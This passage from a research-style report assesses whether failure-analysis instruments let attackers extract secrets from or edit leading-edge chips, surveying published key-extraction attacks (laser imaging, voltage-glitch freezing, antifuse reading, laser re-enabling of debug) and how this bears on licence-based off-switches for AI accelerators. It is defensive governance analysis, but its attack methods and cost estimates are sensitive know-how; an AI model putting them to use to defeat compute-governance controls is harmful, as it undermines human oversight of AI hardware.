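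The electron beam still needs a clear line of sight to the wire. Thermo Fisher says in *Semiconductor failure analysis using electron beam probing* that the beam can probe from either side of the chip. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), another paper with authors from Intel and Nvidia, describes access as more difficult. According to its abstract, laser probing and photon emission "will no longer work" on these chips, and the usefulness of electron beams will depend heavily on whether an engineer can mill access holes with a focused ion beam. High-performance chips will mostly have more than ten metal layers on the front, with much of the local wiring in the lowest one. The proposed method uses test data and simulation to choose where to mill, which requires detailed knowledge of the design.

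### The missing circuit edit

None of these demonstrations is a circuit edit, and the nearest published work deals with different problems. ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) lists a paper on package-level circuit editing, meaning changes to the copper connections outside the die's own wiring. The three featured talks at that year's meeting of ion-beam users covered preparing microscope slices, cutting into packages and adding a surface probe to the instrument. *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow*, by Or Haimson of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, describes backside edits at advanced nodes with a low-energy beam, but the description does not mention chips with power wiring on the back.

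Intel or TSMC may well have edited such a chip without announcing it. They have little reason to tell competitors how they debug a new process, and they are even less likely to publish a failed attempt. Still, the lack of public reports is consistent with the council's 2023 prediction and the weaker economic case for circuit edit.

The access holes for electron beams could change this. To probe a buried wire, an engineer has to mill down to it through the front and leave the chip working, which is already a large part of editing the wire. The engineer then has to cut the wire cleanly or attach a new connection, at the bottom of a deep hole, without damaging its neighbours.

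The depth is a serious obstacle. EAG's claimed 100 nm hole would reach only 2 µm down, and the upper layers of a processor's wiring can be thicker than that. The engineer would have to start with a much wider pit and place it where it would not destroy anything essential. Signals in the upper layers are easier to reach, so a designer who wants to benefit from the new structure has to keep sensitive wiring in the lower layers.

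### Weighing the testimony against the demonstrations

The people who say the tools are falling behind often know the new results firsthand. Endrinal, for instance, co-chairs the session in which Intel's engineers present their X-ray work. Her complaint and their result are compatible, because a laboratory can solve a difficult case with a new method while its routine work gets slower.

Both sides have something to gain. The roadmap is partly meant to persuade toolmakers and funders to invest, and in 2025 its leaders formed an outreach council whose tasks include supporting proposals for government money, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025). Engineers who want investment have a reason to stress the difficulties. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells electron-beam probers, thermal cameras and ion-beam instruments, so it gains if customers believe that their old tools are obsolete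 and the new ones work. Intel also has a stake because it wants outside customers for 18A, who will want to know that they can debug their chips.

Optical methods probably still have some use on chips with backside power, despite the claim that they are finished. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) summarizes a November 2025 discussion among 75 specialists. They called backside power disruptive but reported that detectors sensitive to wavelengths of about 2,500 nm gave better images of chips that have it, so some light evidently gets out. At that wavelength, even a lens with a numerical aperture of 3.3 would resolve only about 460 nm, so these detectors may help to find a fault but are poorly suited to reading individual gates.

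Failure analysis has kept pace in localizing faults, if keeping pace means that at least one laboratory can analyze the newest chips at all. Thermal and X-ray methods have both produced results on chips with backside power. The evidence that laboratories can read individual signals on such chips is less complete. Intel, Nvidia and TSMC are all working on electron-beam probing, but their public abstracts do not report a signal recovered from a processor with backside power.

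Endrinal's testimony deserves the most weight on speed and success rate, where her account of slower, more constrained work is the best public evidence, even allowing for her wish to see more investment. No chipmaker has published how many of its backside-power chips survive preparation, how long a case takes or how often the analyst finds the fault. The rise in 18A yields to a reported 70% is indirect evidence that Intel can trace its most common faults, but it could have learned much about them from test structures and scan diagnosis.

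Chipmakers are developing new localization tools for backside power before customers have the chips, which is earlier than the testimony would suggest. Intel's engineers presented electron-beam probing for backside power more than a year before Panther Lake went on sale, and TSMC's poster on A16 came about a year before the planned start of mass production. The tools may still be slow and unreliable at first. Circuit edit has no comparable public record on backside-power silicon, so an owner who wanted to rewire a governed chip made on A16 could not count on having an established method when the chip came out.

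## Published security experiments and the nodes they reached

A small group of researchers, mostly at universities and security firms, has used the chipmakers' instruments to attack chips that hold secrets. Their published work covers much older process nodes than the chipmakers' own. The newest chip from which they are known to have recovered a secret key is a 20 nm part, from a generation that TSMC began making in volume in 2014.

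### Reading keys with a laser

Many of these researchers work on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer configures after purchase. An FPGA often stores a key for decrypting that configuration, which makes it a realistic target. Researchers can also load it with their own circuits and check their readings against known values.

*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration in which critics of logic locking read key values from a 28 nm FPGA by laser probing. Logic locking adds gates that make a chip malfunction unless it holds the right key, so it resembles the licensing lock on a governed chip. The critics gave their attacker a large advantage by assuming a dishonest foundry that could identify the key registers from the layout files.

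The 20 nm result comes from the key memory of a Xilinx Kintex UltraScale, an FPGA sold with the back of its silicon exposed. A team that included Thilo Krachenfels extracted a key from this family in 2018 by thermal laser stimulation, in which a laser warms the transistors and small changes in the chip's current show which are switched on. In 2021, Krachenfels and colleagues automated the laborious work of locating and interpreting each bit. They trained neural networks on images of a chip holding random keys they had chosen, and did not need to know the chip's layout.

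The researchers took 578 images in just under 20 hours. For 50 key bits picked at random, most training runs produced a network that read every test image correctly. The test images came from the same chip as the training images, and the researchers did not read an unknown key from a second chip, although they expected the differences between chips to be small. The method also requires a training chip whose keys the attacker can set, so it does not work on a key that the factory writes permanently. But such a key often decrypts other keys, which then sit in registers where a laser might read them.

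Krachenfels and colleagues estimated the imaging cost at only $509, based on 50 images taken on a microscope rented with an operator at $300 an hour. Fifty images were enough to learn a single bit, but they used at least 100 to locate all 256 bits, so about $1,000 is a fairer estimate. On a 180 nm microcontroller, their estimate rose from $6,500 to $52,000 when the memory around the key held random data instead of zeros, because they then needed eight times as many images.

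### Masked keys and tamper sensors

Designers who expect probing often use masking, in which the chip holds each secret bit only as several random bits, called shares. The secret bit is 1 if an odd number of the shares are 1. An attacker who can observe *t* points at once learns nothing about the secret as long as there are at least *t* + 1 shares. This is a good defence against needle probing, since the most advanced nanoprobing station on sale in 2020 had eight needles.

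Masking is a poor defence against imaging, as *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) showed on a 60 nm FPGA. The researchers used logic-state imaging, in which the analyst makes the supply voltage ripple slightly and the transistors that are switched on reflect laser light with the same ripple. A single image can capture every register in view, however many shares the masking splits a secret into. The researchers recovered complete keys from masked versions of AES, a standard cipher, loaded on the FPGA. One image was enough when they knew which registers held the key. Otherwise, they needed several images and software that searched for a key consistent with all of them.

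The data must not change while the laser scans, so the attacker usually has to stop the chip's clock. A designer can add sensors that detect a stopped clock or a disturbed power supply and overwrite the secrets. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) evaded several such sensors by lowering the supply voltage very quickly. This stopped the logic before it could overwrite anything, but the registers kept their contents. The targets were two 28 nm AMD Xilinx FPGAs running the researchers' own circuits.

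On the first FPGA, the researchers used logic-state imaging to tell a stored 1 from a stored 0 in a frozen register, which they had located beforehand by making it switch at a known rate. The scan took about 35 minutes. At that speed, reading a 256-bit key one register at a time would take about six days.

On the second FPGA, they sent radio-frequency signals into the power supply and measured the reflections, which depend slightly on what the registers hold. After 20,000 training measurements with known data, they recovered the first of at least 16 bytes in a masked AES key from a single frozen state, averaging up to 400 readings of that state to reduce noise. This method needs no microscope, so the wavelength of light does not limit it. Smaller registers would presumably give a weaker signal, but the experiment does not show how much weaker.

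### Finding the circuit to attack

In all the experiments above, the researchers knew a good deal about the chip or could set its contents. In *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023), Saß, Seifert and colleagues started with a commercial chip whose layout they did not know, Intel's H610 Platform Controller Hub. This companion chip handles USB and other connections for Intel's 12th-generation processors and contains Intel's root of trust, the circuitry on which the computer's other security functions depend. Saß and colleagues call the technology recent but do not name the process node.

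They calculated that an attacker trying a laser every 1 µm across the 8 by 12 mm die, at a tenth of a second per point, would need 111 days. To shorten the search, they varied one of the chip's 12 power supplies at a time and recorded which areas responded. Logic-state imaging reduced the area that might hold the core logic to 10.9% of the die, which would cut the search to about 12 days. A thermal camera left 15.4%, but it scanned the chip in a few hours instead of a day and cost about $200,000, compared with at least $1 million for logic-state imaging. The circuitry on the USB supply took up 1.2% of the die.

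The researchers did not try to recover a secret, and they had to build a circuit board that kept the 12 power supplies separate, since commercial boards join many of them. Still, their result weakens the idea that a small security circuit is safe because nobody can find it among billions of transistors. A designer can make the search harder by powering the security circuit from the same supply as a large block of ordinary logic.

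### Permanent memory on a 40 nm chip

Antifuses, which store a 1 by breaking down an insulator, are the clearest case of small size failing as a defence. On modern chips, that insulator is about a nanometre thick. A scanning electron microscope cannot resolve the damage, so vendors have advertised antifuses as practically impossible to read. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) report in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that at least one well-known security-testing firm also assumed antifuses were safe. They estimate that cutting out the bits of a 256-bit key and imaging them with a transmission electron microscope would cost more than half a million dollars.

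Zonenberg and colleagues found a much cheaper way to read the antifuses on the RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. A focused ion beam charges the surface it scans. The charge drains away through a broken antifuse but not through an intact one, so the attached contacts differ in brightness. The beam only has to resolve these contacts, which are much larger than the hole in a broken antifuse's insulator. The team needed one day to prepare the sample and a few hours on the instrument. They needed only one target chip, but had studied blank ones first.

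IOActive (2025) cites a university that charges $365 an hour for an ion-beam instrument and its operator, so four hours would cost about $1,500. The firm expects a real attacker would buy several samples in case one broke.

Neighbouring rows of memory share contacts, so the reading shows only whether at least one of two adjacent bits is 1. If the neighbouring row is blank, that is enough to recover the key. If the designer stores the opposite of each bit next to it, every reading is 1 and the attacker learns nothing. This protection may last only until someone finds a way to separate the rows, which the researchers think is possible. IOActive considers it highly likely that other products with the same Synopsys memory design on TSMC's 40 nm process are vulnerable too.

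An attacker who wants to change what a chip does may not need circuit edit either. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, used the faint light an RP2350 emits to narrow down an area of the chip, then found two spots where laser pulses switched a protected debugging function back on. A well-protected setting in the chip's permanent memory was meant to keep that function off, but an ordinary register could override it, and the pulses changed the register. Plin located the spots on a single chip. A licence check could have the same weakness if the chip stores the rule securely but then copies the result of the check into a register that a laser can change.

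### Does optical probing stop at 7 nm?

Tan and colleagues argue that the laser attacks on logic locking will not work on the newest chips. At 7 nm and below, they say, it is "very difficult" for any non-invasive optical tool to see individual gates, even with a solid immersion lens. An optical spot about 200 nm wide would cover a cluster of gates whose signals are hard or impossible to separate. A designer could also pack the key gates tightly among others, or choose heavily doped silicon, which absorbs more of the infrared light. The team includes people who design logic locks, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but the physics is standard.

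Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) address the same limit without naming Tan's paper. They answer mainly that memory cells do not shrink in proportion to the process node. They add that an attacker needs only an image that differs in some way between a stored 0 and a stored 1, not a sharp picture of each transistor.

For ordinary logic, the pitches support Tan and colleagues, except that there is no abrupt change at 7 nm. A 200 nm spot covers roughly one transistor at 28 nm, three at 14 nm, five at 7 nm and a dozen at 2 nm. An attacker can still isolate one transistor if its neighbours are idle, but keeping them idle is harder for an attacker than for an engineer who writes the test patterns.

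For memory, cell size matters more than pitch. The first three rows below use the cell sizes that Krachenfels and colleagues measured or cited for their own targets, and the last three use approximate published sizes for the dense memory that fills most of a processor's cache. Without a solid immersion lens, the microscope Krachenfels and colleagues used produced a 1 µm spot.

| Memory | Area of one cell | Cells under a 1 µm spot | Cells under a 200 nm spot |
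|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, 60 nm FPGA | 63 µm² | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Key memory, 20 nm FPGA | 8.7 µm² | 0.09 | under 0.01 |
| Main memory, 180 nm microcontroller | 4.8 µm² | 0.17 | under 0.01 |
| Dense memory, 14 and 16 nm | 0.05–0.08 µm² | 10–16 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Dense memory, TSMC 7 nm | 0.027 µm² | 29 | 1.2 |
| Dense memory, TSMC 5 nm and N3E | 0.021 µm² | 37 | 1.5 |

Krachenfels and colleagues are right about the chips they attacked. The key memory on the 20 nm FPGA has cells nearly twice as large as those on the 180 nm microcontroller, because the designers wanted to limit leakage from the battery-powered memory. Calling this a 20 nm attack is therefore misleading. The key memory's cells are about 400 times as large as the densest ones at 5 nm, so the experiment provides very little evidence about reading dense memory on a current processor.

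Dense memory has already passed the optical limit. The best infrared spot fits within one cell at 14 nm but covers more than one at 7 nm, so the boundary Tan and colleagues give is about right for this kind of memory. They also mention that analysts have read the contents of 14 nm memory, which is consistent with the table, but they do not say whether the memory was in a protected product. Krachenfels and colleagues suggested that neural networks might separate the overlapping signals of smaller cells, but they had not tested this.

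So the dispute depends largely on where the designer stores the key. A key in large, low-leakage cells could be readable on a 5 nm chip with an ordinary lens, provided the back of the chip is still bare silicon. If the key is only ever in dense memory or tightly packed logic, there is no published optical method for reading it.

### Why the public record stops at 20 nm

As of October 2026, nobody is publicly known to have used a failure-analysis instrument to extract a secret from a protected chip made at 7 nm or below. The leading node in production is 2 nm. When researchers published the first attack on the 20 nm key memory in 2018, TSMC was just starting volume production at 7 nm, so the target was about four years behind the leading edge. It is now nearly twelve years behind, and the main experiments of 2025 used even older processes, at 28 and 40 nm. The gap is smaller when measured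 in pitch. TSMC's 20 nm process had gates about 90 nm apart and wires about 64 nm apart, compared with 45 nm and 20 nm for the 2 nm class.

Physical difficulty may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) and Mitard and colleagues (2025) both used an ordinary lens, with a resolution of about 1 µm. A solid immersion lens would have resolved features five times smaller, but they chose targets large enough not to need one.

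Cost also limits which chips researchers can attack. An optical probing system costs about $1 million, which few university groups can afford, but renting one for a hundred hours at $300 an hour costs $30,000. An attack on a new data-centre accelerator would cost far more than that in staff time. Each accelerator also costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the researchers would probably ruin several before one survived the preparation.

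The best-documented reason is convenience, because researchers explain how they choose their chips. Zonenberg and colleagues wanted a cheap chip that was available without a confidentiality agreement and had a large memory they could program themselves. Those criteria ruled out many smartcard chips and most FPGAs. The RP2350 met all of them, and Raspberry Pi was already offering a reward for breaking it. Mitard and colleagues chose their boards mainly for their direct access to the FPGA's power supply. An AI accelerator meets almost none of these criteria.

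Convenience is only part of the explanation, though. AMD has sold 7 nm programmable chips under the name Versal for several years, and researchers can buy development boards for them. Such a board costs far more than an RP2350 but far less than a laser microscope, and would offer much the same freedom to load known circuits and keys. The lack of a published key extraction from a Versal chip is mild evidence that the physics, or the cost of overcoming it, discourages researchers.

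Some attacks may exist but remain unpublished, since a government laboratory that could read a 5 nm chip would have no reason to announce it. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on a related task, recovering a chip's circuit diagram, and found a widening gap between academic research and modern process nodes. They note that the equipment can cost millions of dollars, that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks, and that researchers face legal uncertainty about sharing data. Their review leaves out the optical attacks described here, but the same pressures probably apply to them.

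Secrecy could hide any level of capability, so it is a poor basis for an estimate. The antifuse case gives a small reason not to assume that much is hidden. A professional testing firm had treated the memory as safe when two days' work with a standard instrument could defeat it, so the firm evidently had no unpublished attack of its own. But a lack of published attacks should give designers little comfort, since chipmakers had been producing 40 nm chips for more than fifteen years before anyone published this attack.

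## What a chipmaker's analyst has that an attacker lacks

Anyone with enough money can rent many of the instruments that chipmakers use, yet no published key extraction involves a chip made on a process smaller than 20 nm. One reason is that a chipmaker's analyst also has the design files, control over what the chip does, specially prepared samples, and chips whose defences are switched off.

Security evaluators can test a product with or without its developer's help. *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices* (Herbst, 2024) calls these white-box and black-box testing. A white-box evaluator has detailed descriptions of the countermeasures, chips that the developer has already opened, and the developer's support. A black-box evaluator has ordinary samples and the information any customer can get. A chipmaker's failure analyst works under white-box conditions, while an attacker starts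 under black-box ones.

### How evaluators score the difference

European evaluators use a points system to rate attacks on smartcards. The EU's cybersecurity agency sets it out in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft. Evaluators add up points for everything an attack requires, so a higher total means a harder attack. They score the work of developing the attack separately from the work of repeating it on another chip with instructions in hand. These are some of the highest scores:

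| What the attack requires | Points for developing it | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Design information known to only a few people | 9 | normally 0 |
| Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Several kinds of instrument costing over €200,000 | 7 | 8 |
| More than a month's work | 5 | 8 |
| More than 100 chips | 3 | 6 |
| Removing a very difficult package | 2 | 4 |

Secret design information scores more points than several kinds of expensive instrument for developing an attack. When the points for developing and repeating the attack are added together, the instruments score higher, 15 against 9, because anyone repeating the attack needs instruments again but normally gets the design information with the instructions. The scores are smartcard specialists' judgements, not measurements, and an AI accelerator is a very different product. An attacker may also manage without the design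 information, given more time and expertise.

### Layout files

Engineers use the designer's layout file to steer an ion beam to its target. EAG Laboratories notes that the chip must have some visible features to align the file with, and even then engineers often need more help. According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, it is often best to plan an edit with the circuit's designer, who can identify the right signal and say which obstructing wires the engineer can safely cut.

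An attacker has to reconstruct all of this. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who takes apart other copies of the chip to recover the circuit, then has to find the same spot on an intact chip, where the target is out of sight. At Anderson's price of 30 cents per gate, recovering a security circuit of, say, a million gates would cost $300,000. That price was for smartcards, which have much larger features, so a 2 nm circuit would probably cost more.

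An attacker could also steal the files. ENISA reserves its highest score for information so hard to extract that the developer would probably notice an attempt, even one helped by an insider. But one successful theft would be enough for every chip of that design.

Legitimate engineers sometimes lack layout data too, because companies do not always share it. At a 2023 meeting reported in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, users of layout software asked for a way to rebuild schematics from incomplete data, which would also help attackers. One participant thought this could lead to quick reverse engineering, possibly with AI.

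The design files matter most for editing a chip, because a cut in the wrong place can ruin it. They matter much less for reading a large, regular block of memory. Krachenfels and colleagues interpreted a 20 nm key memory without them.

### Test modes and tester connections

An engineer can load chosen values into a chip, stop it at a chosen moment and repeat the same operation as often as needed. Thermo Fisher Scientific's recommended workflow for advanced chips connects the tester directly to the chamber of the electron-beam prober. Infinita Lab's *Using FIB for Wafer Lot Acceptance and Design Verification*, a company blog post, describes ion-beam instruments with similar connections, which let engineers run test patterns on a chip while they work on it.

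An attacker without test access has to wait for the chip to use its secret in the normal course of operation. Suppose the chip loads a 256-bit key once each time it starts, a restart takes ten seconds, and an electron-beam prober needs 300 repetitions to read one bit. Reading the bits one at a time would take about nine days. If the attacker does not know when the key appears and has to try 100 possible moments, it would take almost two and a half years. An engineer who could make the chip load the key every ten milliseconds would need only about 13 minutes, or a day if the moment were unknown. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

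Test access saves an enormous amount of time, but a patient attacker can succeed without it if the secret appears at a predictable moment. The attacker may also be able to restore test access, as Plin did by using a laser to switch a protected debugging function back on.

### Comparison chips and prepared samples

Analysts often find a defect by comparing a failing chip with a good one. An attacker can easily buy good chips, since nearly every chip on sale works. But an attacker usually lacks a chip with a known secret, like the one Krachenfels and colleagues needed to train their software.

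A chipmaker can also take dies for analysis before packaging them. *“On Wafer” Design Validation Through Complementary Dual-Side Circuit Editing using FIB* describes engineers who edited a piece of a wafer from both faces, reaching one site through the wiring and the other through the silicon. An attacker has to start with a finished package, which in an AI accelerator holds several dies and covers one face of each. Removing the package may ruin expensive chips, but ENISA's low score for this step seems reasonable, because chipmakers also have to open packages when customers return faulty products.

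### Active defences

Chipmakers' analysts rarely have to worry about a chip erasing its data when they open it. An attacker may face light sensors, sensors that detect a stopped clock, or a wire mesh over the circuit that triggers an alarm if cut. These defences have a mixed record. Wang and colleagues report that the hacker Christopher Tarnovsky used a focused ion beam to get past the mesh on an Infineon security chip and read its firmware.

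There is very little evidence either way for AI accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not extensively tested existing protections on these high-performance chips. A sealed enclosure would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat, and even a low rate of false alarms would disrupt a data centre with thousands of chips. Small features do not provide these defences, so a designer who leaves the defences out of a 2 nm chip gives the attacker one of the analyst's main advantages.

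### What favours the attacker

An analyst has to reach the fault, even if it is a single transistor under a dozen layers of wiring, while an attacker can choose the easiest target. A key may pass through a fuse, a memory cell, a register and a wire before it reaches the circuit that uses it, and the attacker needs to read it at only one of these points. Wang and colleagues add that the designer cannot change a chip's defences after manufacture, so attackers can study them for as long as the chip remains in use.

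Attackers may have years to work on a governed chip. ENISA suggests that, as a general rule, an attack is impractical only if it takes longer than three to five years, which is roughly how often card issuers replace a generation of cards and its shared keys. If an issuer cancels a stolen card within days and the card holds only its own keys, an attack that takes a week is too slow. An attacker who owns a governed chip doesn't have to report it stolen and can keep working on it until the end of its working life, about three years. O'Gara and colleagues add that new products may arrive every two years, which would interrupt an attacker's work if the new chips fixed the old weaknesses.

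Attackers can also afford to destroy chips. ENISA's system adds no points for an attack that uses fewer than ten samples. Ten accelerators at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $300,000, which a company or government that wants to unlock thousands could afford. An analyst has plenty of chips with a common fault but may have only one with a rare fault. An attacker can use any copy of a chip, except when extracting a secret that only one copy holds.

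The value of the first successful attack depends on how much it reveals about other chips. If every chip holds the same master key, reading it once breaks them all, and ENISA tells evaluators to give no points for repeating the attack. If each chip has its own key, the attacker has to open every chip whose key is needed, but the first attack still reveals where the key is, so later ones need less time and skill.

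### Reading, understanding and altering

The attacker's goal determines how much the chipmaker's advantages matter.

To read one secret, the attacker has to reach only one place on one chip. The reading doesn't have to be perfect. ENISA's guidance allows for an attacker who measures some bits of a key directly and finds the rest by trial and error. If 20 bits are missing, a computer can often check the roughly one million possibilities quickly. If the secret is in permanent memory, the chip may not have to work any more, as the attack on 40 nm antifuses showed. If the secret appears only while the chip is running, the attacker has to keep the chip working until the reading is finished.

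Understanding a design leaves more room for error because the attacker can destroy one chip after another and combine the results. Failure analysis offers good evidence that this is feasible on a small scale. According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, instrument makers at a 2023 meeting presented measurements of single transistors on 5 nm chips after stripping away the wiring, and one reported success on a 3 nm chip. CIQTEK, a Chinese instrument maker, claims to have prepared slices of 5 nm chips for electron microscopy, so the tools for destructive analysis are no longer limited to the established Western and Japanese suppliers. But an attacker reconstructing a security circuit needs a clean view of every layer across the whole circuit, while an analyst examining one defect needs to see only a few transistors clearly.

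An attacker's hardest goal is to alter a chip and keep it working. They must open the package, reach the circuit, make the right change and leave everything else intact. A governed chip then has to go back under a cooler and run at full power for months or years. If the attacker thinned the silicon to reach the circuit, the silicon will spread heat less well.

A chipmaker's success in failure analysis is weak evidence that this is possible. The laboratory counts a case as a success if the final slice contains the defect, and by then the chip no longer works. A laboratory could therefore find the fault in nine chips out of ten without returning a working one.

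Circuit edit is much better evidence, since an edited chip has to run. In *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, Akerson (2023) warns newcomers that even experts don't succeed every time, although his employer sells the instruments. At a 2023 meeting, users of layout software wanted the software to warn them if a planned edit might damage a sensitive circuit or change its timing. An attacker with a partly reconstructed circuit would have more trouble predicting such effects than these engineers, who had access to layouts.

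According to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, analysts will need a circuit-edit instrument just to locate faults on chips with backside power. An attacker who only wants to read a signal on such a chip may therefore also need an instrument made for altering circuits.

### Advanced editing for hire

The ability to edit advanced chips has spread beyond the companies that make them. EAG Laboratories has advertised edits on 7 nm chips since August 2020, and says that larger semiconductor companies often send their toughest edits to outside laboratories even when they can do some edits themselves. If that is right, some of the best operators work at laboratories that outside customers can hire.

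EAG is selling a service, and its claim has gaps. EAG names no 7 nm chip or customer and gives no success rate. It says that engineers can copy an edit onto "hundreds" of devices, but in a similarly worded note on 28 nm chips it says a "handful or tens". It does not explain the increase or say that anyone has produced hundreds of edited chips at 7 nm.

Other laboratories offer less than EAG. Eurofins FQL, a Japanese laboratory that also belongs to the Eurofins group, edits only chips from 2 µm down to 28 nm, according to its page *LSI circuit correction*. If even laboratories in the same group differ this much, probably only a few operators offer editing at single-digit-nanometre nodes.

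An attacker with a larger budget could buy an instrument such as Thermo Fisher Scientific's Centrios HX, launched in February 2022 (Hall, 2022, *Thermo Scientific Centrios HX offers precise circuit edit solution for fast prototyping*). Thermo Fisher's *FIB circuit edit using the Centrios HX Advanced Circuit Edit System* also promotes the instrument for chips with buried power rails, but this is a sales claim without published results.

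Buying or renting such a machine also leaves a trail. According to ENISA, manufacturers generally control most of the second-hand market for specialized tools, and few people can operate these tools well, so customers often hire the operator along with the machine. A service laboratory that asks for the designer's layout files may notice that a customer lacks them. These obstacles would matter to a company trying to hide an attack, but much less to a government with its own laboratory.

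### How long the lag might be

The public record gives a few rough measurements of the delay between a node's entry into volume production and the first evidence of each capability:

| Capability | Node | Volume production | Public evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring single transistors, chip destroyed | 3 nm | 2022 | November 2023 | about 1 year |
| Measuring single transistors, chip destroyed | 2 nm | late 2025 | October 2026 | about 1 year |
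| Circuit edit with layout files (vendor claim) | 7 nm | 2018 | August 2020 | about 2 years |
| Reading a key from large memory cells | 20 nm | 2014 | 2018 | about 4 years |
| Reading a key from a protected chip | 7 nm or below | 2018 | none by October 2026 | more than 8 years |

People may have had each capability before they announced it, so the true delays could be shorter. But the first three rows describe work done with a chipmaker's advantages or on samples that did not have to survive, so an attacker would usually need longer.

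A well-funded attacker could plausibly read a secret from large memory cells under bare silicon one to four years after the node enters production. Altering a small logic circuit would probably take at least two years, and possibly longer than the chip stays in service. There is no public example from which to estimate the delay for chips with backside power.

The delay also starts when the node enters volume production, rather than when a particular chip launches. AMD launched its MI455X less than a year after TSMC began making 2 nm chips in volume, so attackers had little time to prepare. An accelerator launched on the same process in 2028 would give them more than two years to practise on other 2 nm chips before it went on sale.

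These estimates rest on five rows of evidence, one of which is an advertisement and another an absence of results. A secret government programme could already be faster than any of the estimates, while good sensors and a separate key in every chip could make an attack take longer. A serious published attempt on a 7 nm programmable chip would narrow the range considerably, even if it failed.

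## What AI chip governance proposals assume about small geometry

Designers of governed AI chips have mostly treated small features as one of several obstacles to an attacker. They rely more on making the attacker repeat the same work many times and on detecting attempted attacks.

### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the most explicit appeal to feature size. It proposes an off-switch made of thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across an accelerator. Each block does a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as sending packets of data left or right. It also stores a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations go wrong.

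To raise the allowance, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authorizer, such as a regulator, which signs a licence for that nonce with a private key kept elsewhere. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the nonce has changed.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. The main opponent is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion, and Petrie treats defence against a nation-state as a more ambitious goal.

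Petrie lists six defences against physical tampering. One is that AI chips are made on nodes below 7 nm, with features smaller than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. Another is the large number of blocks. Petrie also suggests placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slip damages the chip, and designing each block so that one edit can't defeat it. The last two are hiding some blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layer of stacked memory, and putting the chip in a secure enclosure.

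The claim about feature size is only loosely true. A gallium beam can be several nanometres wide, while even on 2 nm-class chips the finest wires are about 20 nm apart. The larger problems are aiming the beam and the hole it leaves. The paper Petrie cites is about beam placement at 14 nm, so the difficulty predates 7 nm. The qualification "most common" also matters, because Intel's engineers have edited the company's 10 nm chips with a caesium beam, and the finest wires on those chips are about as close together as on TSMC's 7 nm process. A project with $1 billion could look for less common tools.

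The off-switch doesn't depend heavily on small geometry for protection. An attacker with a beam that could edit any transistor on a 2 nm chip would still have to defeat thousands of blocks.

### Physical access in the other proposals

O'Gara and colleagues say that small features hinder attackers, but that the electron microscopes and focused ion beams that help them are getting cheaper. They call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. Small geometry is tamper-resistant at best under these definitions, since some relevant attackers are states that can afford a laboratory.

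In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a separate processor that monitors an accelerator from inside a secure enclosure. They expect attackers to use failure-analysis tools to image a device and modify it. They think whether attackers can do this to many devices depends on how often a modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes. Evading a licence might mean modifying thousands or millions of devices.

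Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and logic. Well-funded groups without state backing could carry out some physical attacks. Nation-states have access to failure-analysis laboratories and could realistically edit circuits, probe them or reverse-engineer a whole chip. Ansari therefore accepts that these tools can reach the newest chips, but calls it "economically implausible" to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. The paper gives no calculation to support that claim.

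Other designers leave out physical attacks. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes on-chip monitors to protect AI hardware against attacks that flip stored bits. It excludes microprobing on the grounds that microprobing defeats all hardware without tamper resistance equally.

The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. Petrie also co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report, and Ansari draws on several of these works. None of the proposals reports an experiment on a leading-edge chip.

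### One edit or a thousand

Ansari's claim about cost can be checked with simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that one edit succeeds and *n* the number of edits needed to unlock a chip. Smaller features reduce *p*, and redundancy increases *n*. If the edits are independent and a single failure spoils the chip, the chance of unlocking it is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that one edit succeeds | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
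|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These values are illustrative, since nobody publishes success rates for edits at the newest nodes. If each edit succeeds with probability *p* = 0.99, an attacker who had to make 1,000 edits per chip would ruin about 23,000 chips for each one unlocked. To unlock half the chips, the attacker would have to fail no more than about 7 times in 10,000 edits.

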